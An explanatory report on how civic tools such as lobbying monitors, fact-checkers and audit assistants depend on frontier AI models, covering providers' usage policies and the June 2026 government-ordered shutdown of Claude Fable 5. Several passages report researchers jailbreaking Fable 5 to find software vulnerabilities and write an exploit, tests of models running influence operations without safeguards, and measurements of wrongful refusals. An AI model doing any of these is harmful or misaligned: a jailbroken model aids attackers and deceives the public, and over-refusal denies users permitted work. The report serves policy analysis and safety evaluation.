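# Dependence of Empowerment Tools on Frontier AI Models They Cannot Control

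## What are empowerment tools, and what do they depend on?

Empowerment tools are software that helps people understand public affairs, deliberate, organise, or check those who hold power. Many of them now rely on large language models, AI systems that read and write text. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, mostly belong to a handful of companies. A small newsroom or charity cannot build one, so it pays to use a company's model. The companies that own these models also lobby governments, and some of them run the largest online platforms. A tool for monitoring powerful institutions may therefore depend on a model owned by one of those institutions.

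### Four kinds of tool

CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, runs a monitor of the state legislature called Digital Democracy. Anyone can use it to search what was said in public hearings, the bills legislators introduce and the money donors give them. Reporters also get tip sheets of anomalies that OpenAI's models flag in bills and transcripts. In JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, a case study from a team at the London School of Economics, the newsroom's chief executive, Neil Chase, likened these tips to notes in a reporter's notebook. Reporters treat them as leads and discuss them with editors before pursuing a story. Students verify the transcripts and match statements to speakers, which lets the site connect testimony with donations. Integrity Watch EU is a similar monitor for Brussels. Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU’s ear?*, introduced it as a daily-updated guide to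 a lobbying register of more than 17,000 organisations.

Fact-checkers struggle instead with volume. Full Fact, a British charity, makes software that collects text from news sites, television, podcasts and social media and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. A classifier then labels each claim by type and drops those that nobody can verify, such as predictions. The software also looks for repeats of claims that the charity has already checked. Full Fact built the classifier on BERT, a language model that Google released for others to use, and trained it further on its own labelled examples. For matching, it has added a generative model, which needs far fewer examples and so adapts more easily to new languages. The charity also uses Google's Gemini to draft questions about government pledges, but people do the fact-checking, as its data scientist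 David Corney explained in JournalismAI's *Full Fact*.

Deliberation platforms help a group too large for one room work out what its members think and where they agree. Roche and Ruiz report in *AI of the People, by the People, and for the People* that groups in Michigan and Taiwan have used Talk to the City, an open-source example. Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that writes group statements and tested it with 5,734 Britons discussing questions such as Brexit and immigration. Participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's and ended up less divided, as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni recounts in GeekWire.

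Auditors and regulators use assistants that search their own records. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, built one called ChatTCU. When an auditor asks a question, the program searches the court's databases for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Newer versions also help draft decisions, analyse appeals and check financial reports. Users have exchanged more than 4.3 million messages with it since 2023, and the TCU has given the source code to more than 160 public agencies, including audit bodies in Chile, Honduras and Mongolia.

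### Why people want them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers one argument for such tools. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and represented. A government funded by oil revenue has less reason to do so, and one funded by taxes on AI profits might have just as little. As AI gradually replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken, even without a sudden takeover or an AI system that seeks power. Losing influence over the economy also weakens people's influence elsewhere, since companies can use their economic power to shape law and public opinion. This process ends with humans unable to command resources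 or affect outcomes, perhaps irreversibly.

The remedies Kulveit and colleagues list include faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They also propose measuring how much AI takes part in lobbying. But they warn that where AI runs much of a bureaucracy, human review of it "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

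*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, argues that such accounts share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose ground. The case for a lobbying monitor holds even if that assumption is wrong, because it depends only on the more ordinary premises that organised money influences law and that few citizens have time to read the filings.

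### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

A hosted model runs on the servers of a provider, the company that owns the model or runs it for others. The tool sends text to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers set during training, are public. The makers of a fully open model also publish the data and code used to train it.

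| | Hosted | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can inspect | Answers, plus any documentation the provider publishes | The weights and the model's internal workings, but usually not its training data | The weights, the training data and the code |
| What the user can change | Instructions and supplied documents; sometimes further training on the provider's terms | The model itself, through further training | The model and the recipe behind it, given enough money to train again |
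| What the user can keep | Instructions, own code and past answers | A working copy, within the licence | A working copy and the means to rebuild it |

The word "open" often obscures the difference between the last two columns. Roche and Ruiz credit open-source models with making code and training data public for inspection. This is true of fully open models, but many developers who call a model open release little beyond the weights. A tool's own code is also separate from the model it uses. The agencies that received ChatTCU's code can read and change all of it, but each still has to find a language model to use with it.

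A group can run an open-weight model on its own machine or rent it from a hosting company, and if that company raises its prices, the group can take the same model elsewhere. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) tried several models for summarising lobbyists' position papers, including OpenAI's hosted gpt-3.5-turbo and the downloadable Vicuna-7B. Anyone who saved the Vicuna file can rerun that step years later, but rerunning it with gpt-3.5-turbo is possible only if OpenAI still serves the same version.

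### A lobbying monitor, layer by layer

Suppose three people want to know who lobbies the US Congress about data centres. Lobbyists file a report every quarter, in which they choose a broad issue area from a list and describe their work in a free-text field. The group uses a program to download the new reports and send each description to a hosted model. They have instructed the model to name the policies at stake and flag any report that probably concerns data centres, even if it never uses the phrase. One of the three checks the flagged reports, and the group publishes the results on a website and in a newsletter.

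A keyword search would be cheaper but would miss some relevant filings. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "data centers" for the advocacy group Public Citizen. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on AI issues in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and warned that any search for specific phrases undercounts. An organisation that reports lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may well mean data centres. A model can interpret that phrase using information about the client, but its answer is an inference, so a person needs to check it.

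The Senate supplies the data and sets the terms of access. The U.S. Senate's *Terms of Service for Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Document Downloads* allow 120 requests a minute to users who register for a key and 15 to anonymous users. At one request per document, downloading 20,000 documents would take under three hours with a key and about 22 hours without one. The Senate may change these terms or end a user's access "for any other reason in its sole discretion". It can also move the data. According to a notice on the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports* site, the site would close after 30 June 2026. Programs using the API had to switch to a new address, and a monitor whose owners missed the notice would have stopped updating.

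Still, this is the most dependable layer, because the law requires Congress to publish the filings, the House offers its own lobbying data (which Public Citizen used), and the group can keep whatever it has downloaded. A less visible weakness is that lobbyists write the reports themselves, and a model reading them can't recover what was left out. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, found that 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed relevant earlier federal jobs.

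At the model layer, the group controls its instructions and its choice of supplier. The provider controls nearly everything else. It can retrain the model, retire it, raise the price or rewrite the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do. The provider may also appear in the lobbying filings that the group uses the model to summarise. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Washington watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta, which also develops AI models, spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Some lobbying is reported under other names. Tanglis and O'Grady note that OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Data Center Coalition,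 a trade group that hired its own lobbyists. If the three people use a model from either company, they are therefore asking it to summarise its owner's lobbying. This conflict of interest is a reason to test the summaries, but it is not evidence that they are slanted. POGO adds that the companies' positions differ and that some favour more oversight.

Computing power may come from yet another company. In its deployment guide for other agencies, TCU (2025) lists GPT-4o running on Microsoft's cloud, Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Amazon's. According to the guide, using the models is the main cost, and it varies widely with the model and the volume of work. The guide also says an agency can replace any of the services with an equivalent if it adjusts the code, and three lobbying researchers could do the same with some extra programming. With a hosted model, the provider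 and its cloud supplier decide how much capacity a customer gets and at what price. If the researchers downloaded a model instead, they would have to choose and pay for the hardware themselves.

Readers then have to find the results, and search engines and social networks largely control whether they do. Full Fact attaches a standard label called ClaimReview to its articles so that they appear beyond its own site. The fact checks in Google's Fact Check Explorer, a collection from many organisations, appeared more than four billion times in Google Search in 2019. Reach on that scale depends on how Google chooses to display results. The monitor's newsletter will reach far fewer people, but the group holds the mailing list itself.

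Some empowerment tools also depend on funding from technology companies. Full Fact (2025) announced in October 2025 that Google had ended its support, after giving more than £1 million the year before, directly or through funds it backs. Technology companies had supplied over a third of the charity's income for several years. Full Fact believes Google made the decision because it felt a need to please the US administration. CalMatters expanded Digital Democracy to Hawaii with help from a grant programme that Google supports.

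### Capability, neutrality, availability

Whether the monitor can do its job depends on three tests. The first is capability, or whether the model performs the task well enough, which here means spotting disguised data-centre lobbying without inventing any. The group can measure this with little effort. The researchers who studied the European Parliament labelled 200 randomly chosen documents by hand to estimate how many contained policy positions (about a quarter did). Three people could label 200 filings the same way and count the model's misses and false alarms.

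Neutrality means that the tool's output is not slanted in favor of the provider, a government or another party under scrutiny. A crude check is to have the tool summarize a filing by the model's owner, then summarize it again with the owner's name replaced by a cement company's, and compare the two summaries. This would reveal softer wording about the owner, but not a topic that the model leaves out whichever company is named.

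Availability is whether a tool will continue to have access to its model at a known price and on known terms. A tool can do well on capability and still lack availability. More than 25 Arab fact-checking organisations tried Full Fact's software in a partnership from 2023 to 2025, and reported that it made media monitoring faster and simpler. They then lost the software because of Google's funding cuts, according to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, although no model had been switched off.

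A model that does well on one test may do poorly on another. The best hosted model may read filings most accurately but leave the group exposed to its provider's decisions. A downloaded model remains available and unchanged, but downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Even when service is steady, a group may grow cautious about a company it cannot work without, a concern known as infrastructural capture.

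### Access and power

Etzioni's essay, written for the 250th anniversary of the United States, presents the cases that AI harms democracy and that it helps. Pessimists point to cheap mass surveillance, lost jobs and industrial-scale forgery. Optimists point to expertise for people who could never afford a specialist, and tools that find agreement in a divided public. Etzioni noticed that the pessimists are arguing about who controls AI and the optimists about who gets to use it, so both can be right. He compares AI to a dam and its power grid, where a few owners hold the turbines but anyone can plug in. A frontier model costs $20 a month to use, but about half a dozen companies own the weights and data centres.

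The comparison to electricity makes the arrangement look better than it is in one respect. Electricity lights every page equally well, whoever wrote it, but a model's owner can influence what the model tells a reader about the page. Etzioni ends by calling for a grid, by which he means broad, cheap access to AI for all Americans. That would answer the optimists' question, but the pessimists' question would still have to be settled in the disputes he mentions over open weights, chip exports and ownership.

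OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) makes the fullest case that access to AI is itself a form of power. It describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value most people and countries get from it. OpenAI's typical power user draws on seven times as much computing power as its typical user. OpenAI's answer is to spread use through a free, ad-supported version of ChatGPT, an API for developers, and tools that people can adapt to purposes the company did not foresee. It also argues that accurate information creates agency, because people make better decisions when they know what is happening.

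Three people can now have every filing read each quarter, a power they lacked before, and CalMatters has trained more than 60 outside reporters to use its database. But lobbyists can use AI too. Etzioni cites the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who predicts that AI will optimise lobbying and draft "micro-legislation", small provisions that quietly benefit one group. If heavy users gain most, as OpenAI's figures suggest, a well-funded lobbying firm may gain more from equal access than the volunteers who monitor it. OpenAI's essay treats agency as a matter of use and does not discuss who can change the terms of that use or end it.

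Roche and Ruiz go to the other extreme. They use the policy researcher Elizabeth Seger's list of what "democratising AI" can mean: wider use, a wider say in design, a fairer share of the benefits, and public control over how AI is governed. They rank public control highest and call access meaningless if the systems behind it spread misinformation, bias or authoritarian values. Digital Democracy makes so strong a claim hard to accept. CalMatters has no say in how OpenAI trains its models, yet reporters have used the tool for many stories about money and influence in California. However, the newsroom has no assurance that OpenAI will keep offering those models on terms it can accept.

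## What do providers' usage rules forbid civic groups and watchdogs to do?

Anyone who builds on a hosted model accepts the provider's usage policy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote theirs in autumn 2026. Neither company excludes watchdogs, and a group that only uses a model to read public records is unlikely to break either policy. The risk grows when a group asks voters or officials for something, probes the model's safeguards, or collects data that a platform doesn't want to share. OpenAI restricts campaigning and lobbying even when they are honest, while Anthropic now mainly restricts deception.

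### OpenAI's ban on campaigning and lobbying

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, whether the advocacy is open or implied. The restriction applies to all users, including volunteers.

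Campaigns can do much of their work with OpenAI's models. They can prepare internal briefings, summarise polls and public records, analyse data, think up slogans and draft a speech for a person to give. OpenAI forbids them to generate mass emails or texts, personalise advertisements or work out which voter should receive which message. Personalised messages are forbidden even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI also bans campaign chatbots that talk to voters, donors or the media.

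Earlier versions of the rules were stricter on paper, prohibiting political uses outright and giving fundraising emails as an example, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The thread quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, telling the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was trying to stop "the scaled use".

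The help page repeats OpenAI's ban on lobbying but defines only campaigning, so a group writing to a legislator can't tell whether one letter counts as lobbying or only a mass mailing does. This matters more to many civic groups than the campaigning ban does, because American charities may not support candidates at all but may lobby within limits, and many do.

### Anthropic's move from advocacy to deception

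Anthropic started with a broader ban and has loosened it in stages. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from political advocacy and lobbying. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) extended the ban to everyone. Users could not promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and the policy's definition of lobbying included trying to sway public opinion on specific legislation. Read literally, the policy ruled out using Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a leaflet against a rise in bus fares.

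Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained why the company relaxed its blanket ban. Anthropic had thought the ban appropriate while the effect of AI-generated content on democracy was unknown, but users reported that it also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. The update is useful evidence because the provider itself reported that a rule meant to protect democratic debate had hindered participation in it.

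Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026 and loosens the political rules again. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts and found that the ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting has gone. Anthropic has also stopped classing automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, so a lobbying monitor that posts such summaries no longer has to have a person review them or disclose that AI was involved, though having an editor would still be wise.

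Anthropic's usage policy now has a separate section on deception. Users may not run fake personas or news outlets, hide who is paying for a message, or plant content on supposedly independent sites to influence search engines and AI systems. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company already prohibited this, but under several headings. The section does not restrict a civic group that campaigns under its own name.

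Watchdog work may be more exposed to a change in enforcement. In 2025, Anthropic reserved the right to act if it learned of a violation. It can now act if it suspects one, although Rijo notes that it also added warnings and limits as milder responses. Some honest work can easily look suspicious. For example, a researcher studying a disinformation network has to give the model a great deal of disinformation.

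Google, Meta and xAI have put fewer limits on political uses. Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, banned misleading claims about democratic processes and tracking people without their consent, but not campaigning or lobbying. Meta's 2025 policy for its downloadable Llama 4 models also had no clause on campaigning or lobbying, and xAI's January 2025 policy mostly required users to obey the law and do no harm.

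### Rules that affect investigations

Watchdogs study named people, which OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict. OpenAI prohibits monitoring or profiling individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic prohibits tracking a person's movements, online activities, communications or associations without consent, even by analysing data already collected. A chart of which lobbyists met which ministers is, on its face, an analysis of associations.

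Anthropic exempts journalism and aggregated analysis from this section, provided nobody uses them "for the purposes prohibited above". The proviso is close to circular, since tracking people without their consent is one of those purposes. The sensible reading is that reporters may examine officials' public conduct but may not stalk them, though Anthropic decides how to read it. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, repeats the ban on monitoring people's online activities but not the exemption.

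Anthropic also forbids using Claude to look for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorisation, which might come through a published programme that invites such reports. An outside expert who suspects that a benefits agency's website leaks personal data therefore needs the agency's permission before using Claude to check. The rule has a good reason, since attackers would ask the model much the same questions as researchers.

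Anthropic also prohibits circumventing the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". It lists this under fraudulent and abusive practices, which suggests it had fraudsters in mind, but the wording doesn't limit the ban to them. A social network that bans automated data collection in its terms can therefore limit what researchers may do with Claude.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. To stop depending on a hosted model, the lobbying monitor's owners could have that model label 20,000 filings and then train a small open-weight model on the labels. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for training any AI model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI bans only the training of models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own, but a small model built to take over the job is arguably a substitute. OpenAI also counts labels,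 scores and corrections as training material. Its reason for the ban is that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That concern is serious for a general-purpose chatbot but much weaker for a program that sorts lobbying reports. Full Fact avoided the question by training its claim classifier on its own labelled examples.

Groups also need OpenAI's approval to offer a service that lets third parties use its models directly, but not to offer an application with a model built in. For example, a charity could publish a lobbying monitor with a built-in model without approval, but would need approval to run a gateway through which 50 local newsrooms sent their own requests to OpenAI's models. Anthropic bans reselling or passing on access to Claude by unauthorised means.

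### Five cases

The table applies the November 2026 policies of both companies to five projects. Several answers turn on words that the companies have not defined.

| Project | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying monitor | Yes | Yes, with some doubt about profiles of named people |
| Tenants' campaign | Research and speeches, yes; mass letters to officials, probably not | Yes, if it is honest about its backers and its automated messages |
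| Ballot-measure chatbot | Not if it takes a side | Yes, if users know it is an AI |
| Audit of the provider's own model | Benchmarks, yes; uninvited safety tests, no | Bias tests, yes; jailbreaks only with permission |
| Scraper of political advertisements | Depends on the method and the data | Not if it breaks the platform's terms |

**Lobbying monitor.** OpenAI expressly allows advocates to summarise public records for internal use, and studying lobbyists is not lobbying. Publishing the findings is not campaigning as long as they don't promote a candidate, party or measure. A privacy objection would be weak because the law requires the names in the filings to be public, but it would be stronger if the group began following individual lobbyists' social media accounts. If the newsletter started generating letters for readers to send to their senators, the project would move into what OpenAI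 calls lobbying, a term it does not define.

Suppose a tenants' association wants repairs from a landlord and a rent cap from the city council. Pressing the landlord falls outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning because no candidate, party or ballot measure is involved, but pressing the council looks like lobbying. The association could reasonably ask a model to help with a member's speech for a hearing, which is close to an example on OpenAI's list of permitted work. Asking it for 500 individually worded emails to councillors would risk breaking the rules. Anthropic's 2024 rules would have prohibited the whole effort. Its current rules allow the association to advocate openly, but automated messages to officials must not conceal that a machine produced them.

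The tenants may have more trouble with a rule about advice. If the association wants to tell a particular tenant how to respond to an eviction notice, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation first, and the tenant must know that AI was involved. OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved when tailored advice needs a licence. The tenants who most need the tool are those who can't afford a lawyer. Still, a tenant can lose their home because of a wrong answer about a deadline, and Anthropic doesn't require a review for general explanations of the law.

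OpenAI bans public-facing campaign chatbots, including one that argues for a ballot measure, however small the group behind it. A newsroom's chatbot that explains the measure and sets out both sides should be acceptable, because campaigning requires advocacy. But OpenAI's definition includes implied advocacy, so a lopsided answer about who pays for the measure could put the newsroom in breach even if it didn't intend to take a side. Anthropic permits both chatbots if they tell users they are talking to an AI and do not mislead them about the measure.

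OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" of its models, which should cover a watchdog swapping the company names in a filing to see whether the summary changes. It prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around its safeguards, but does not explain where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. Checking whether the model will write false voting information more readily for one party than for another tests both bias and safety. Anthropic has no general ban on uninvited testing and asks users to report biased outputs, but it requires prior permission for jailbreaking, which means tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions. Either company can therefore refuse to authorise the tests most likely to embarrass it, though each also has a reason to want some control, because an attacker can claim to be an auditor.

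**Scraper of political advertisements.** Researchers collect advertisements from a social network to find out who is paying to reach whom. If they use an archive that the network provides and keep to its conditions, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy forbids this. If the network bans scraping, writing the scraper with Claude would probably breach Anthropic's rule on other platforms' terms. Anthropic's exemption for journalism would not help, because it covers only the section on surveillance. OpenAI's usage policy has no such rule, but it bans breaching other people's systems and compromising their privacy. Whether it allows the scraper would depend on how the scraper gained access and whether it gathered data about the people who saw the advertisements.

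### Who can get an exception

Since at least June 2024, Anthropic has reserved the right to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its usage restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its policy has no matching provision for newsrooms, charities or academic watchdogs, though they can ask for authorisation to jailbreak a model or train on its outputs. Security and life-science researchers can also apply to programmes for verified users.

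OpenAI's exceptions are wider in principle. It may exempt "specific partners" from some restrictions when the use benefits society, and nothing in that wording excludes a civic group, but the example it gives is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments on compliance, all of which an organisation with a legal department can document more easily. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also describes free access to models for cyber defence, offered to state election authorities and registered makers of voting systems. Google's 2024 policy came closest to a public-interest exception that a watchdog could invoke, since the company reserved the right to waive its rules where substantial benefits to the public outweighed the harm.

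Government customers don't get everything they want. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). A tenants' association can't make a refusal expensive for the provider the way a defence ministry can, because all it can do is take its small account elsewhere.

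### Enforcement and mistaken refusals

The best-documented early case concerned FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells policy data and serves lobbyists. In 2023 it announced that it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the lobbying and advocacy industry. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that OpenAI told FiscalNote not to advertise the product for politics. FiscalNote removed that language and said it had never meant to break the rules. One of the products involved, VoterVoice, helps well-funded interests send officials hundreds of millions of targeted messages. OpenAI did not object to another, SmartCheck, which coached grassroots groups on improving their email campaigns. MarTech Series' *FiscalNote Launches PolicyNote MCP in the OpenAI App Store* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted a FiscalNote service for following legislation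 into its app store in March 2026. For this one customer, OpenAI treated research and coaching as acceptable and mass messaging as a problem.

In January 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. A start-up called Delphi had built it for a political committee that supported Phillips. The bot told users that it was an AI, but OpenAI cited its bans on campaigning and on impersonating people without their consent. A ballot-measure chatbot built on OpenAI's models would also have to do more than disclose that it is an AI to comply with the company's rules.

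Neither case involved a watchdog, and two cases show little about everyday enforcement. Semafor pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI did not publish regular figures on how often it caught violators. Since February 2024, the company has published reports on the abuse it finds, but these do not measure how often it enforces its rules by mistake. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) has the same limitation. It found requests that broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, so such violations are evidently rare, at least on the consumer app. The figure does not show how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked, or how the rules affect tools that use Claude through the API.

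Anthropic has tested for wrongful refusals more directly. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how the company's models handled 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content or civic engagement resources. An appropriate response meant refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one error in 600 requests.

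That is good evidence that these models did not refuse ordinary civic requests just because they were political. It is weaker evidence about watchdogs. Anthropic chose the prompts and judged the answers against its own policy, so a perfect score shows that the model applies the rules accurately, but the test would not reveal a rule that is too broad. If the company had run such a test in 2024, it would have counted a refusal to write the leaflet about bus fares as a success. The test also measured only the model's replies, not decisions about accounts. Those decisions matter more to a tool with thousands of readers, because a suspension takes the whole tool offline instead of blocking one request.

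### Mass persuasion and the cost to small groups

OpenAI presents its campaign limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments time to adapt to AI. One reason to want that time is that legislators may not be able to tell AI-written emails from human ones. Semafor reported that Cornell University researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators, who were only slightly less likely to answer the AI-written ones. If they can't tell the difference, anyone with a model can fake a groundswell of public opinion, which makes real constituents harder to hear.

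Newer models could take over more of the work. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks when safeguards were removed, but Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. In simulated conversations where a person led the operation step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Because the models don't stop every attempt, providers have reason to monitor accounts too.

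The privacy rules have a similar justification. A program that can assemble a minister's contacts from scattered records can also assemble those of the minister's former partner or a whistle-blower. A provider that sees only the requests often cannot tell which use it is helping with.

These arguments support limits on deception and covert tracking better than they support a ban on lobbying. A trade association can pay staff to write to every member of a legislature, so OpenAI's rule only denies it a cheaper method. Volunteers without paid staff may have no other method. But in FiscalNote's case, the rule restricted a service for well-funded interests and did not affect the one for grassroots groups. Lifting the rule would also let well-funded interests send far more messages than they do now, so small groups would not necessarily gain.

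Anthropic's approach is easier on a small group that is open about what it is doing, but a million automated letters labeled as such would comply with its disclosure rule and could still swamp a legislator's office. OpenAI's limit on scale addresses that problem but also catches some modest, honest campaigns. OpenAI could lessen this drawback by defining lobbying as carefully as it has defined campaigning, so that a tenants' association would know whether it may ask ChatGPT for help with a single letter to the council.

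## Can access to a hosted model be withdrawn, and has it been?

Yes, in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after releasing them. Fable 5 was available again after 19 days. Providers more often limit access in quieter ways, by offering a new model to selected partners first, retiring an old one, raising the price, or attaching conditions that a group with confidential sources may be unable to accept.

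### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocked many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive based on export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The directive required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The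 law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The directive left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Companies that resold access had to stop offering them too. Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many models, told customers it did not know "if or when" Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

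Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A lobbying monitor built on Opus 4.8 would have kept working, but one that had moved to Fable 5 that week would have stopped until its owners chose another model and checked that it could still spot disguised data-centre lobbying. Greenberg Traurig warned of a particular risk for software that adopts a provider's latest model automatically, since its owners may not know which model they are using. Any newsroom or charity using Fable 5 lost access along with everyone else, but few could have come to rely on a model that was three days old, and losing Opus 4.8 would have hurt far more of them. The episode is therefore better evidence of how fast access can end than of how much a shutdown harms civic tools.

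### The evidence and Anthropic's objections

The government feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details and that officials described the evidence only verbally. The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude. They had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that other companies had also warned the Commerce Department.

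Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order blocked only a capability that people could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

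Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also objected to recalling models over one narrow jailbreak, because no provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks and such a standard would halt nearly all new releases. The second objection is stronger for anyone who depends on hosted models, because a standard that any model could fail at any time gives customers no way to judge which ones are safe to build on.

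### How Fable 5 came back

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and slightly later for customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

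In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

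Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and those requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model had got worse. A group that had tested its tool on the original version could no longer be sure that its accuracy figures applied.

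Better identity checks might have spared Americans the shutdown, but they would have made the order more effective against everyone else. Brazil's federal audit court lists a Claude model among those that ChatTCU can use. If a future order covered that model and Anthropic could sort its customers by nationality, the Brazilian auditors would lose access while an American lobbying firm kept it. No such order has followed, but the June directive was worded to cut off foreigners and let Americans keep access.

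### Other ways to lose access

Access can also change without a government order. Providers hold models back by choice, usually for safety, and change products and prices for commercial reasons. They can also suspend an account for breaking a usage policy, as OpenAI did with the developer of Dean.Bot. These causes call for different remedies. A customer can bargain with a provider over price, but most customers could only wait or switch models while Anthropic negotiated an end to the June order.

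| Case | Main cause | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government order | Nobody had access for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | US government request | Only approved partners had access at first |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's choice | Access for selected partners only |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | Google's choice | Cyber defenders had it about two weeks before others |
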